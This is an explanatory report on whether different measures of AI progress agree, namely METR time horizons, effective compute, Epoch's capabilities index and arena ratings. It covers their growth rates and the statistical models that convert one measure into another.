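# Do different measures of AI capability agree on how fast AI is improving?

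## The four units and what it means for them to agree

Researchers have no single agreed measure of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They use at least four units to track how fast large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are improving: the length of task a model can complete, the computing power that went into the model, a combined score over many tests, and a rating from head-to-head comparisons. Each unit has its own growth rate. Forecasters and AI companies quote these rates when they argue about how soon AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, and the answer can change a good deal depending on the unit.

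Two models show the difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. Epoch AI, a research institute, computes a combined score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 has 150 points and Opus 4.6 just under 155. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. In January 2026 METR (2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and in March METR (2026) put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 3.4 times as long. (The March figure includes a statistical correction that lowered recent models by up to 20%. Applied to GPT-5 as well, it could raise the multiple to about 4.2.)

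From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, ECI rises by only five points, on an index at 150, while the METR figure triples. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 126 points on ECI and a METR figure of 3.5 minutes. The advance from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore about a fifth as large as the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in ECI points, but more than twice as large in minutes.

### What each unit records

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) proposed the **time horizon**, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, 50% unless another is given. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs. METR observes how long people take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (about 230 tasks in the 2026 version), and whether a model passes or fails each task over several attempts. Where it has no human times, it estimates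 them. These estimates matter most for the longest tasks, since as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR then calculates the horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace at a 50% success rate, according to one of the unit's main authors, writing for METR (2026). People often misread it as how long a model works unattended, but models usually finish much faster than people do. A 50% success rate also does not mean an even chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warned that figures above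 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its next account of the trend, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

**Effective compute** is the only one of the four units that measures what goes into a model rather than what comes out. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it from the number and type of chips and the length of the training run. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, and researchers estimate that gain by comparing how much compute an old and a new method need to reach the same score. Effective compute is training compute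 multiplied by this gain. If a developer uses ten times the compute of an earlier run, with a method that needs a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold, because the older method would have needed thirty times the original compute to do as well.

A **composite index** gives each model one score computed from its results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. This report uses Epoch AI's ECI as its example. Epoch starts with a table of benchmark scores between 0 and 1, which is incomplete because no model has taken every test. Some scores come from Epoch's own test runs and independent leaderboards, and others come from developers, who may report only their best. Epoch requires at least four results before it gives a model a score. It then estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, using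 item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places all other models relative to these two.

An **arena rating** is based on comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another model, sees two models' replies to the same request and picks the better one. The arena's operator uses these wins and losses to calculate an Elo-style rating, like those used in chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to one, so the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time. Epoch leaves these ratings out of ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so arena ratings are separate evidence from the index.

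### Three ways of quoting a rate

Growth in time horizons is usually given as a *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. Growth in ECI and arena ratings is given in *points a year*, and growth in effective compute in *orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year*, where an OOM is a factor of ten. Doubling times and OOMs a year convert into each other exactly. A doubling time of *d* days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) a year, and the base-10 logarithm of that factor is the number of OOMs a year.

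In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the same set of measurements. They differ only in where the trend line starts. The last column shows what a one-hour horizon would grow to after two years at each rate.

| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time | Yearly factor | OOMs a year | One hour becomes, in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 0.56 | 13 hours |
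| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 0.84 | 48 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 1.24 | about 300 hours |

The shortest doubling time is a little under half the longest, which does not sound dramatic, but the yearly factor is almost five times as large and the gap widens with every further year. A doubling time quoted without its starting date therefore means little. Newsroom America gave four months as the doubling time on METR's original plot, which would be growth of eight times a year. The original paper gave about seven months since 2019, or 3.3 times a year, and added that the trend might have sped up since 2024. (All three rates in the table predate the March correction, which lowered recent models more than old ones and so would lengthen the doubling times slightly.)

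Points a year cannot be converted into a yearly factor without further information. Epoch's figure for ECI is 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For non-reasoning models it is 6 points a year. Epoch says these slopes are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and the newer one is 2.3 times as steep. For a sense of scale, the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points apart and came out a little over a year apart.

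A rate also depends on which models the line is fitted to. Most published rates come from *frontier trends*, which are lines fitted only to models that set a new record when they were released. Epoch's reasoning line is fitted to 13 such models out of well over a hundred in its table. It excludes Opus 4.6 because GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155.07, a tenth of a point higher, two months earlier. Using only record-setting models makes sense for anyone asking what the best available model can do, and it keeps small, cheap models from lowering the line.

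However, a trend fitted only to record-setters ignores time that passes without a record. Between Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Epoch's data cut-off on 1 September, no model beat Fable's 162.5 points. The fit gained no new data in those twelve weeks, and the extended line had reached 165 by late August. A lull affects the fitted trend only when the next record arrives and falls below the line.

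### Interval and ratio scales

Whether it makes sense to call one model "twice as good" as another depends on the type of scale, and temperature is the standard example. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Celsius is an *interval scale*, meaning that equal differences represent equal amounts. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the two temperatures are 283 and 293, a difference of about 3.5%. A scale with a true zero is a *ratio scale*, and "twice as much" has a meaning only on a scale of this type.

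Minutes and arithmetic operations have a true zero, so time horizon and effective compute are ratio scales, at least as measures of human working time and of computation. Arena ratings are an interval scale. A 300-point gap means the same odds of winning anywhere on the list, but a rating of 1,500 is not 25% better than one of 1,200.

Epoch says ECI is also an interval scale, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. This claim rests on assumptions in the statistical model, not on anything like the physics of heat. If the claim holds, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is a quarter of the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, whatever zero point and unit size Epoch chose. Opus 4.6 is still not "3% better" than GPT-5, because Epoch could have put GPT-5 at 50 as easily as at 150.

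Taking the logarithm of a time horizon makes every doubling a step of the same size, so exponential growth in minutes becomes a straight line. Steady growth on an index and exponential growth in minutes can therefore describe the same history, provided that each doubling corresponds to the same number of index points. Much of the apparent conflict between the measures over the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 comes from comparing index points with raw minutes. In doublings, that step is 1.75, about 30% of the 5.9 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is much closer to the fifth that ECI gives, though still not the same. The logarithm does not settle whether minutes or doublings are the right way to count capability.

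### Three tests of agreement

"Agree" can mean several things, and two units may agree in one sense while they differ in another.

The weakest form of agreement is in **ranking**, which means that the units put the same models in the same order. Taking logarithms never changes an order, so it doesn't matter whether a unit's scale is linear or logarithmic. The units can still differ, though. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) are nearly tied on ECI, at 150.00 and 149.97, while METR's January table gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon about 50% longer, 320 minutes against 214. But METR's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap heavily, and a reversal or gap between closely ranked models is weak evidence of disagreement. Rankings are more informative when they cover many models or when the gaps are wide.

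Agreement in **shape** is a stricter test, which requires the trends to bend at the same dates. If models began to improve faster at some point in 2024, every sound unit should have a bend there, whatever its scale. The comparison has to use the logarithms of time horizons and effective compute, but untransformed index points and ratings. An exponential trend plotted in raw minutes keeps getting steeper, so it would seem to disagree with any straight line.

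The most demanding test is whether the **conversion rate** between two units, meaning how much of one goes with one step of the other, stays constant. When Epoch launched ECI, about 5 points went with one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rate always held, ECI's 14 points a year would equal 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, and horizons would grow sevenfold a year. At 3 points per doubling, the same 14 points would mean a doubling every 78 days, and horizons would grow about 25-fold a year. Two units that pass this test also pass the shape test, because a bend in one must then appear in the other. But units can pass the shape test and fail this one if their trends bend in the same month by different amounts.

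People already rely on a constant rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam described the five-point rule, applied to the 80% horizon, as a common rule of thumb. He reproduced an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, derived from an index internal to Anthropic. METR's older suite stopped being reliable at 16 hours, so the estimate depends on the conversion holding in a range where nobody had checked it. Naam's own objection is that tasks inside AI companies are much messier than benchmark tasks.

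None of the three tests can show that a unit measures capability in the everyday sense. ECI and the time horizon both rely on tasks with answers that can be scored. If such tasks leave out something important, the two units could agree perfectly without measuring it.

A single pair of models is also not enough to establish the conversion rate. Opus 4.6 is 5 points and 1.75 time-horizon doublings ahead of GPT-5, which gives 2.9 points per doubling. But when METR counted only the tasks it has never made public, about 85% of the suite, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' moved by 5 to 10%. With the lower figure, Opus 4.6 is roughly one doubling ahead of GPT-5, and the rate is back near 5 points per doubling. The drop in Opus 4.6's time horizon came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks.

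## How ratings, accuracy and time horizons convert into one another

Ratings, accuracy and time horizons all rest on the same formula for the odds of winning a contest. Where that formula fits the data, a gain on one of these scales determines the gain on the other two. The conversion rate between index points and time-horizon doublings, however, can only be found by observation.

### From contests to task lengths

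The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive number, its strength. If two competitors have strengths *A* and *B*, the first beats the second with probability *A*/(*A* + *B*), or odds of *A* to *B*. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery, an image it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player puts in as many tickets as its strength, and one draw decides the winner, so a player with 20 tickets beats a player with 10 two times in three. Strength is a ratio scale, since doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent.

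An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

Ten times the strength adds 400 points and twice the strength adds 120, at any level. The 400, the base of the logarithm and the constant are conventions from chess. With natural logarithms and no constant, the logarithm of strength is usually written θ and called ability, and the difference between two abilities is the log-odds of winning:

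P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, the logistic curve, turns log-odds back into a probability. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

The opponent does not have to be a player. A test question can take its place, with a difficulty *b* on the same scale as ability, and a correct answer then counts as a win:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Psychometricians call this the Rasch model. It is also called the one-parameter model because it describes each question with a single number. If one test-taker has twice another's odds of answering an easy question correctly, the first also has twice the odds on a hard one, so the comparison does not depend on which questions the two face.

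Accuracy converts to the same scale because, on questions of equal difficulty, the log-odds of a correct answer (the *logit* of accuracy) equal ability minus difficulty. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, which is worth 70 Elo points. A rise from 98% to 99% is worth more, 122 points, because it roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1.

The last step replaces difficulty with the length of the task. If difficulty grows in proportion to the logarithm of the time *t* that a skilled person needs, the formula becomes METR's curve:

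P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), or as odds, (h/t)^β

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI model has a 50% chance of success. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers for each AI model from its passes and failures. If every AI model had the same β, this would be the Rasch model, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability.

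### What one doubling of the horizon is worth

Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, its successor has a horizon of two hours, and β is 1. On a one-hour task, the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so the success rate rises from 50% to 67%. On a 15-minute task it rises from 80% to 89%, and on a four-hour task from 20% to 33%. The gains in percentage points differ, but the odds double in each case, which is a gain of 0.69 units of log-odds, or 120 Elo points.

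If β is 0.85, which is closer to what METR's data give, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 2^0.85, or 1.8. Success on the one-hour task rises from 50% to 64%, a gain of 102 rating points. A 400-point lead corresponds to a horizon 10 times as long if β is 1, and 15 times as long if β is 0.85. With β at 0.85, the 1.75 doublings from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to about 180 points, or odds of 2.8 to 1.

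These are points won against tasks, but they also have a meaning between the two models. Let both attempt the same task, and set aside the cases in which both succeed or both fail. With β at 1, the newer model is the one that succeeded in two out of three of the remaining cases, on short tasks and long ones alike. (The odds that only the newer model succeeds, against only the older one, are the ratio of their separate odds, and the task's difficulty cancels out.)

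Strength can increase without limit, even as the success rate on a fixed task levels off near 100%. As the horizon doubles repeatedly from one hour to 32 hours, success on a one-hour task rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Fogelson and colleagues use this difference to show that two developers' models can converge on one metric while the gap between them persists on another.

Readers can calculate the slope, β, from a model's published 50% and 80% time horizons. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4:1, so the 80% horizon equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). METR's original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is close to four, so β is about 1.01.

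### Why longer tasks should be harder

The algebra allows any slope β, but Jacob Hilton's post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a response to an earlier model of Ord's, gives a reason to expect a slope of 1. Hilton's idea is that a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain a very hard subtask. He assigns a task one random number per subtask, and assigns an AI model more random numbers the stronger it is. The AI model completes the task if its highest number beats the task's highest number. Each number is equally likely to be the highest of all, so an AI model with *m* numbers completes a task with *n* numbers with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the number of subtasks is proportional to the task's length, β should be 1 for every AI model.

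Hilton tested this by running METR's own code on the data from its original paper. The slopes of the 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5, averaging about 0.86. The human baseline, fitted the same way to people's attempts, had a slope of 0.56. The table shows what one doubling of the horizon corresponds to at each of these slopes.

| Slope β | Success on a task at the old horizon | Elo points per doubling | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
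|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 (GPT-3.5, the steepest) | 69% | 136 | 29% |
| 1 (Hilton's prediction) | 67% | 120 | 25% |
| 0.85 (near the average) | 64% | 102 | 20% |
| 0.71 (GPT-2, the shallowest) | 62% | 85 | 14% |
| 0.56 (human baseline) | 60% | 67 | 8% |

The prediction is fairly accurate for a formula whose slope can't be adjusted to fit the data. Hilton's explanation for the shortfall was that errors in the measured task lengths flatten a fitted curve. METR later found that these errors are large, which supports this explanation. About 80% of individual human timings fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four.

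The model that Hilton was answering is from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord treated a task as a chain in which every link must hold. If an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Fogelson and colleagues give the version with discrete steps, which they take from work by Sinha and others. If each of *n* steps fails with probability ε, the agent completes the task with probability *q* when

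n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

At an error rate of 1% per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. At 0.5% it is 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

Ord's curve has one adjustable number, the half-life, compared with two for METR's. He overlaid his curve on METR's plots for six models and judged that it fitted about as well overall, but he ran no formal comparison. Ord's curve predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, while Hilton's model predicts 0.25.

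The two models give quite different conversions. The next table again compares a model with a one-hour time horizon and a successor with a two-hour horizon.

| Task length | Hilton's model (β = 1) | Elo gain | Constant chance of failure per minute | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% → 89% | 120 | 84% → 92% | 128 |
| 1 hour | 50% → 67% | 120 | 50% → 71% | 153 |
| 4 hours | 20% → 33% | 120 | 6% → 25% | 280 |

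If success depended only on a constant hazard (the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far), doubling the time horizon would not add a fixed number of rating points. The same improvement would add many more points on long tasks than on short ones.

Hilton conceded that neither model was right. Ord's constant hazard leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and Hilton's own model leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that he admired Bradley–Terry models but found it odd to compare the agent's best draw with the task's best. He thought it more natural to have the agent pass a series of challenges of varying difficulty, so that its success rate is the product of its chances of passing each one. This gives Ord's model if all the challenges are equally hard, and something close to Hilton's if one is much harder than the rest.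 Ord called the constant hazard a first approximation that he expected others to improve on. Hilton thought the data too noisy to fit a combined model and recommended staying with METR's two-number curve.

Hilton's slopes count against a constant hazard that is the same for every task. Under that model, the success rate falls exponentially with task length. The slope of its log-odds against the logarithm of task length is then never below 1, and is 1.39 at the 50% horizon. Twelve of Hilton's 14 slopes are below 1. Ord had noted a possible reason in a footnote to his paper. If some tasks have a higher hazard per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential, even when each task's hazard is constant.

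In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that found a falling hazard for every AI model. The reanalysis used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. Zhao then argued in a single-author preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), that this kind of evidence cannot settle whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. Zhao proved that any METR-type curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in its size. Constant, falling and even rising hazards can all produce the same curve.

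Repeated runs of the same task help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run succeeds at a two-hour task, since both cases amount to two hours without a failure. Across 20 models in the newer of METR's two public data releases, the median estimate was that two runs both succeed about as often as one run does on tasks 1.6 times as long, rather than twice as long. Taken at face value, this suggests that the hazard rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than human time. But the evidence is fragile. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten strongest models clearly departed from a constant hazard.

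This dispute has little effect on the conversion near the 50% horizon, where the curves nearly coincide, but a large effect at high reliability. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of 52 seconds under a constant hazard, 36 seconds under METR's curve with β at 1, and 16 seconds with β at 0.85. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, and the data do not clearly favour either curve.

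### Where the conversion fails

All of these conversions depend on the property that made the Rasch model useful, namely that a given step of ability changes the odds by the same factor on every item. That property disappears once items differ in discrimination, meaning how steeply success rises with ability. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item its own slope *a*:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

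One unit of ability now multiplies the odds of success on an item by e^a, where *a* is the item's slope. That factor is 1.6 if *a* is 0.5 and 7.4 if *a* is 2. On any single item, equal steps of ability still produce equal steps of log-odds, but the size of those steps differs between items, so a gain in ability has no single value in Elo points. The order of difficulty can also change, because an item with a steep slope may be harder than another item for a weak model but easier for a strong one.

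METR's curve has the same problem in another place, because METR lets the slope vary between AI models but not between tasks. Suppose model A has a 60-minute horizon and a β of 1, and model B has a 90-minute horizon and a β of 0.6. Model B ranks higher by horizon and succeeds more often on eight-hour tasks (27% against 11%), but it succeeds less often on five-minute tasks (85% against 92%). The curves cross at about 33 minutes, so the Elo gap favors model A on tasks shorter than that and model B on longer ones.

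The size of the slope differences between real models therefore matters, and some of the apparent differences are noise. METR compared several ways of fitting its data by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results. A single slope for all AI models predicted best, which favours a fixed conversion, at least on METR's tasks. Individual slopes also depend on the version of the data. Zhao found slopes of 1.07 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5 in the older release, but in the newer one only one of 20 models had a slope above 1. A comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* claims that the slope had already reached the human one with Claude 4.5. If that were true of all new models, a doubling would equal about 67 points.

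Failures on very easy tasks distort the slope too. The logistic curve approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter, so a few careless errors on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9, which would make a doubling of the time horizon worth around 110 Elo points instead of around 70.

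Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem, because guessing puts a floor under scores. With four options, a model that knows nothing still scores 25% on average. Suppose one model knows the answers to 20% of the questions, another knows 40%, and both guess at the rest. They score 40% and 55%, which converts to a gap of 105 Elo points. Converting the 20% and 40% they actually know gives a gap of 170 points. Anyone who converts such scores has to correct for guessing first, and this simple correction assumes that guesses are purely random.

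Draws complicate ratings because the Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses. Chess counts a draw as half a win, so a player who wins 64 games out of 100 and loses 36 scores 64%, as does a player who wins 28 and draws 72. Both results give a lead of 100 points, which in the formula means odds of 1.8 to 1 for a win against a loss, even though the second player never lost. Fogelson and colleagues note that strength can grow without limit in a game without draws, but if strong players always draw, a better player may have no way to show it.

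Tasks of equal length can also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all one-hour tasks are easy for a model (88% success) and half are hard (12%), for an average of 50%. For a better model to average 67%, its odds on *each* task have to be more than four times as good. That is a gain of 250 Elo points, compared with 120 if the tasks were all equally hard. METR's data contain evidence of such differences. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the pairings of a model and a task, the model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. METR's curve would predict about 60% if tasks of equal length were equally hard. The conversions above therefore apply to a task picked at random from those of a given length, and they understate the change in the odds on any particular task. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't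 distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and found that the 80% horizon shifts by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a typical task or to the average over all tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, as the last step of the derivation assumes. They estimated the shape of the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes therefore gains much less ability than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. Their fit predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version did. When they plotted the models' Rasch abilities directly, however, the result was almost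 identical to METR's chart. A straight line in log time seems to be a good approximation for the suite as a whole but a poor one for models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

Even for a single model, the fitted curve may not match the accuracies it was fitted to. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% (± 15 percentage points) of the one- to two-hour tasks, but its 59-minute horizon converts to about 41% for a task in the middle of that range. The horizon came out lower because the model solved none of the two- to four-hour tasks, where the curve would have predicted about 25%.

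Errors of this sort may follow a pattern. In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Cozmin Ududec examined the gaps between METR's curve and the actual results, and found that groups of AI models tended to deviate from the curve in the same direction on the same tasks. He then fitted a model in which the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of passing each step, given success on the earlier steps. The pattern among the AI models disappeared, but a similar pattern among the tasks remained, and he could not explain it. One number per AI model and one length per task are evidently not enough to predict the results fully.

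Changing the tasks can change a model's rating even if the model stays the same. For example, removing METR's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by the equivalent of about 75 Elo points at a slope of 0.85. Arena ratings involve a bigger change of tasks because they come from a different kind of contest. A model that doubles its horizon gains 100 to 120 points against METR's tasks, but the formula doesn't convert those points into arena points. Finding out whether 100 arena points correspond to one doubling, three or none requires models with both measurements.

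## Composite benchmark indices and their points per year

A single benchmark usually separates the best models for only a year or two before most of them score near the top. A composite index can follow progress for longer, but models have often taken different tests. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is, so it can compare models that have no test in common. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs each model on the same set of tests and averages the results. Epoch's scale can continue for years, although old scores shift a little whenever Epoch recalculates it. The Artificial Analysis average is easier to interpret, but the series breaks each time the company replaces its tests.

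### How Epoch compares models that took different tests

ECI uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the September 2026 data cover about 230 models. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), a collaboration between Epoch and Google DeepMind. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table, and the average model had about seven.

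The formula is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, and the same gain takes about 35 points.

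An invented example shows how a model can get a score comparable with other models' scores without taking every test. Models A and C took different tests, and model B took both. The figures in brackets are predictions for the missing results.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken (6%) | 130 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 140 |
| C | not taken (94%) | 50% | 150 |

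If the two tests have the same slope, B's odds of 4:1 on the easy test and 1:4 on the hard one put its ability halfway between the tests' difficulties. A's ability equals the easy test's difficulty and C's equals the hard test's, so B is halfway between A and C. If the scale sets A at 130 and C at 150, B gets 140 and the slope is 0.139.

The comparison of A with C depends on B. If B had scored 30% on the hard test, that test would look easier, and C would get only 146 on the same scale even though its own result was unchanged. Comparisons linked by only a few models are therefore fragile. According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has a version of ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's because the two datasets overlap too little.

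The example also has to assume equal slopes. With a separate slope for each test, there would be five unknowns and four scores, so many solutions would fit perfectly. Ho and colleagues had about five scores per unknown, but some benchmarks had very few. They chose the values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on extreme values.

Epoch has since replaced this with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The method assumes that most slopes lie near a typical value and estimates their spread from the data. It makes no such assumption about capabilities. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so noisier benchmarks count for less. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, which could delay a very strong model's entry if it scores above 90% on older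 tests and below 10% on the newest ones.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a point. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the scale with two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which it places 20 points apart. On the scale Ho and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. One of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so their frontier trend of 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 ECI points a year.

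### What 14 points a year means

The 14 points a year come from an analysis of September 2026 data, in which Epoch AI also extended the line. It reaches 168 in mid-November 2026 and 170 at the end of the year, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model at that date. (The analysis estimates uncertainty by refitting resampled data, so it appears to predate the Bayesian method.)

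Because benchmarks have different slopes, a year's gain of 14 points on the index multiplies the odds of success by about 19 on ARC-AGI but only about 3 on WeirdML. If the best model scores 20% on both tests today, the best model a year later should score about 83% on ARC-AGI and 43% on WeirdML. A steady rate on the index can therefore mean fast progress on one benchmark and slow progress on another.

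Epoch's error ranges describe a model's position relative to the two anchors, which have no uncertainty. The ranges are narrow near GPT-5 and wider further from it. GPT-5.1 has 149.6 points, with a 90% range of 148.6 to 150.8. The range for Claude Fable 5, the record-holder in the September data, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and that 6.5-point width equals more than five months of progress at the current rate.

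### What changes the rate without a new model

Epoch AI fits all scores together, so new benchmark results can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used an earlier edition of the data, lists OpenAI's o3-pro at 148.75 points and o3 at 146.76. By September 2026 their scores were 147.51 and 147.06. The gap had fallen from about 2 points to less than half a point, a change equal to nearly six weeks of frontier progress.

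The anchors may have changed too. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch gave the upper anchor as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but the later table lists GPT-5 at its high setting with 150 points. If the high setting is more capable, each point now represents slightly more capability than at launch, so the same progress would add fewer points per year.

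The choice of benchmarks has a larger effect. Ho and colleagues refitted the trend 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks. The median barely changed, at 0.54 units a year, but 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, or roughly 10 to 15 ECI points a year.

The slope also depends on which record-setting models the line includes and where it starts. Removing GPT-5 Pro, which set a record by only 0.3 points, leaves the slope almost unchanged at 14.2 points a year. Several of the 13 records belong to the "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which use more computation per answer and cost more. Excluding these versions and recalculating the records from Epoch's table gives a slope of about 13.2 points a year. A line through only the records from GPT-5 onwards rises by about 16.7 points a year.

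Epoch's analyses differ in a similar way. One from April 2026 found 15.5 points a year after a break in early 2024, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Frontier AI Capability Growth Has Nearly Doubled in Pace Since Early 2024*. That analysis started its fast period some months earlier than the September one did, and it included models released before 2023, which the September one leaves out. Ho and colleagues found that adding such models cut their long-run average from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. A range of 14 to 15 points a year is a fair summary of Epoch's published figures, but other reasonable analytical choices give 13 to 17.

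The penalty on extreme slopes, or its Bayesian replacement, matters most for new and difficult benchmarks. If two leading models score 2% and 5% on such a test, a slope of 0.21 implies a gap of 4.5 index points between them, and a slope of 0.08 implies a gap of 12. A handful of low scores is weak evidence about which slope is right, so the estimated gap depends heavily on the assumption about typical slopes. The two models' results on other tests limit the resulting error. Ho and colleagues suspected a related problem, that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most scores on them are close to zero.

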